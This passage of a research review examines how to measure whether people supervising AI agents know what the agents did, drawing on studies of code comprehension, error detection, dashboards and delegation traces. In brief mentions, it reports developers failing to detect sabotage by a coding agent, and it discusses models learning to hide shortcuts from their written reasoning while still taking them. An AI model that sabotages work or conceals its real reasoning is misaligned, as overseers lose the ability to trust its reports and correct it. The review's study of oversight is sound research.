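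The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from snippets included in some questions. Six questions tested recall, such as which functions the code contained or which of two equivalent snippets was theirs. The other six were about what a snippet was for, or how the website would behave if the snippet changed. A language model tailored the questions to each student's code. As a check that the wording didn't give the answers away, two students tried 12 of the recall questions without having seen the code. They got 38% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

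Agent users built more accurate websites in less time than chatbot users, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly four in five chatbot users scored higher than the average agent user.

Part of this gap may matter little, like a forgotten call sign, since developers rarely need to remember which of two equivalent snippets they used. But agent users were also worse at explaining what a snippet was for, even with the snippet in front of them. The quiz seems to measure something useful, since students with higher scores later extended their websites more accurately without the agent, once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version.

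Students who reviewed the agent's changes still averaged lower on the quiz than the chatbot users. The seven who approved changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. The seven had also done better on an earlier web programming test.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) let participants see the code during the comprehension test. The 35 participants, from students to professional developers, each wrote one short program alone and one with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four errors in each program the participant had written and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

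| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking | Finds that participants put down to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

This method resembles SPAM because participants could look at the code and the researchers measured both speed and accuracy. Using the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming, but they took half a minute longer to look for errors. That trade-off is worthwhile for a short program, but it may be less so for a large system that developers have to maintain for years. People who use an agent that edits files itself might also know less about the code than people who use a chatbot.

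Neither experiment measures situation awareness in Endsley's sense, because finished code doesn't change. A developer could score well on a quiz about finished code and still not know that the agent has just started deleting old files.

### Finding an agent's mistakes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether people notice a web-browsing agent's errors. In their first study, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

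In the second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary of its work:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links to evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the list's advantage may be due to easier tasks or to chance. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They knew roughly what the agent had done, but not that one step had gone wrong.

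A third study tested a new display built around the list. Another group of 12 found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. A designer who measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the new display was a clear success.

An agent's mistakes are often small. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searched for flats in Highland Park, Michigan, instead of Detroit. It had correctly filtered for student housing and sorted by price, so a user who skimmed the page would have seen mostly the right settings.

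Experiments like these probably make people look more vigilant than they are at work, because the researcher asks them to check and there are many errors to find. Two-thirds of the answers in the second study were wrong, and participants in *ReUseIt* (2025) looked only at tasks that agents had failed. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

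Error detection also depends on knowledge of the subject as well as awareness of the agent's work. A user may know that the agent chose the ordinary aquarium ticket price but not that local residents pay less. Asking "Which price did the agent use?" as well as "Is the answer right?" would help show whether a user who missed the error didn't know what the agent had done or didn't know the aquarium's prices.

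### Timed questions about a log

An experiment in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to SPAM. Eight people each studied records of two agent runs, one in the researchers' new interface and one in an existing interface. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the new interface, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the existing one.

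Both differences were statistically significant, but part of the gap in accuracy comes from one participant who got only 50% right with the old interface. The other seven averaged about 84% with it.

The times are a useful measure of how quickly people can find things in a log. They are weak evidence about awareness, because participants had neither delegated the work nor followed it, and could tell from the quiz questions where to look. At 90 seconds a question, differences in reading speed would make it hard to detect differences in what people already knew.

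Even with a complete record, the researchers found after the experiment that one question had no correct answer and two others had more than one defensible answer.

### How aware users feel

Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that shows what several coding agents are doing. Sixteen developers worked on one software project with it and one without it, then rated statements from 1 to 7:

| What developers rated | Without the dashboard | With it |
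|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finished or needed them | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Feeling in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The first two gains were large and significant, the third narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, and the fourth could easily be chance. Developers also finished more tasks with the dashboard. But nobody asked them what any agent was doing, so the study doesn't establish whether they knew more or only felt better informed. The logs could have provided a partial check, since the time between an agent's request for help and the developer's reply suggests how soon the developer noticed the request.

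Self-ratings may work better for developers than for pilots. In Oertel's experiment, each extra point in people's ratings of how well they understood a program, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 20% less time per error found. Balepur and colleagues also found that people's ratings matched their quiz scores to some extent. One likely reason is that developers know when they haven't read something, whereas a pilot can't tell that he has missed an enemy behind him. Ratings are probably much less reliable for mistakes in work that people have read and accepted, as the misplaced confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study suggests.

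People's reports of past trouble have the same weakness. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about times when an agent had handled a task unexpectedly. Without prompting, participants often didn't remember the range of failures they had encountered. When the researchers described various failures, participants thought the more severe ones would be harder to notice. If they are right, users' reports will leave out many of the most severe failures.

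### A query set for a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging customers twice when they double-click "Pay". The agent first edits the checkout page so that the button works only once. A test then shows that reloading the page still causes a second charge, so the agent restores the page and changes the server to reject repeat payments. A researcher pauses the agent, hides its log and asks the developer:

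| Query | Source of the correct answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Which files are different from when you handed over the task? (level 1) | A comparison of the saved versions | Overlap between the two lists |
| Is the agent working, waiting for you or finished? (level 1) | The status recorded just before the pause | Right or wrong |
| Why did it drop its first approach? (level 2) | The failed test and the steps around it in the log | Right or wrong, from four options |
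| What will it do next without asking you? (level 3) | Its permissions, and what it does after the pause | Right or wrong, or part marks |

For the list of files, researchers can borrow a formula that *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, uses for SAGAT answers:

score = items in both lists / items in either list

Suppose the agent has changed four files, for payments, orders, settings and tests. The developer names payments, tests and the checkout page. Two files are in both lists and five are in at least one, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Missed files and wrong ones both lower the score, so naming every file in the project wouldn't give a perfect score.

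The score depends on how the query is worded. The agent edited the checkout page but then restored it, so if the query were "Which files has the agent edited at any point?", the page would count as correct and the score would rise to 3/5.

The formula also gives every file the same weight. Forgetting the tests lowers a user's score as much as forgetting the settings, although a wrong setting could stop every payment. Researchers should ask separately about the choices that matter most.

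Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, suggest a way to find such choices. They searched 100 coding sessions for user objections and traced each one to an earlier decision by the agent. In one example, the agent's clean-up would have deleted data that the user wanted to keep. Reviewers eventually agreed on 93 of the 100 cases. The researchers used these decisions to test AI monitors, but queries about them would also work well for people. The method misses decisions that users never noticed, so experts would have to add some.

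The query about the agent's next step matters because people can dislike what an agent does even when the agent succeeds. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that 20 students who used the agent OpenClaw for everyday tasks regretted delegating when it acted without first showing them what it would do, including when they rated the result a success.

### When to ask

Random freezes suit controllers, who follow the traffic continuously. If an agent works for 40 minutes and the developer looks at it for four of them, a random freeze has a 10% chance of coming while the developer is looking. With three random freezes, there is about a 73% chance that none of them does.

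The answers would then mainly show that the developer was away, which may have been sensible. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorts users into four groups by how they work with an agent, one of them hands-off. These users would score low on random freezes with almost any display.

It makes more sense to question users when their awareness is about to affect a decision: when they return, when the agent requests approval, or just before they accept the work. Eight of the 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study wanted to leave the agent running and return later. Researchers should ask on only some of these occasions, chosen at random, or users will start studying the log to prepare.

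The objection about memory also applies to the log, since a developer has no reason to memorise a list of files that a computer can show at any time. But looking things up can be slow. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading agents' messages before they tried to change anything. Developers also have to suspect a problem before they look for it. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a developer who stopped an agent after seeing it use a wrong item from its memory, a problem that had been hard to notice in the long logs of earlier tools.

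Researchers could therefore ask some queries with the log hidden, to measure what users would act on without checking it, and others with the log open, to measure what they can find out by checking. The two sets need different queries, because users would otherwise learn from the first set what to look for in the log.

### What the log can't settle

An agent's log can be wrong about what the agent did. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, one log recorded that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A researcher who scored answers against the log would have marked "three" as correct. Wherever possible, researchers should score answers against what the agent actually produced or changed, such as the cart, the files or the sent mail.

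The agent's next step may not be settled when the researcher asks about it, because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. AgentGUI can save a session and restore it with its files, so researchers could resume 20 copies of the paused session, cut off from real customers and accounts, and score each answer by the share of copies that take that step. If 14 copies run more tests, five update the database and one asks for permission, "run more tests" would score 0.70 and "update the database" 0.25. A question about what the agent is allowed to do without asking has a definite answer, but it tests knowledge of the settings more than awareness of the current situation.

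The agent's reasons are the hardest to establish. Language models often write out their reasoning as they work, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that such explanations may not match the process behind the result. If a company penalizes a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them. A user who read that reasoning carefully could then give a wrong account of why the model acted as it did, and a researcher who scored the answer against the reasoning would mark it correct.

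In the payment example, the agent appears from the log to have dropped its first approach because the test failed. Researchers could check this by restoring the session to just before the test and running 20 copies in which the test fails and 20 in which it passes. If 18 copies drop the approach after a failure and only three after a pass, the test result was probably decisive. If 17 drop it even after a pass, the agent would probably have dropped it anyway. Without such a check, it is safer to ask users "What reason did the agent give?", although this question, like one about a robot's display, tests only whether they read what was shown.

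### Proposals for tracking delegation

Two proposals from 2026 would measure more than a single quiz can, but neither has any data behind it yet.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes recording what users do while they work with an AI system. A "delegation trace" would show how much of the task the user hands over, how they check the work, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. For the payment bug, a trace might show that the developer delegated the whole repair, opened two of the four changed files, and stopped the agent before it updated the database.

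The proposal grew out of a study in which 56 people watched videos and judged an AI system's answers to questions about the videos. In 79% of the cases where people reported high trust, they still said they would check the AI's work on a similar task or do without its help. A trust rating therefore can't show whether someone will check the AI's work. However, these were stated intentions, and Chiatti and colleagues haven't yet built or tested the tracing method.

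Traces don't interrupt anyone, but a developer can open a file without understanding it, just as a driver can look at a car without noticing it. Chiatti and colleagues propose adding occasional questions about trust at checkpoints. Replacing some of these with questions about the agent's work, such as which files it has changed, would show whether the checking had left users better informed.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, build on the idea of team situation awareness and propose comparing the person's expectations with the agent's. They call the match "projection congruence". It covers both what each expects to happen and how each weighs competing goals, such as finishing quickly and avoiding risk. They don't specify how to measure it.

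One could ask the developer and the agent separately what the next three steps will be and compare their lists. The agent may not follow its own forecast, so its list would need checking against what it then does. Agreement could also be misleading, since both might expect a database update to go smoothly when it is about to erase a week of orders.
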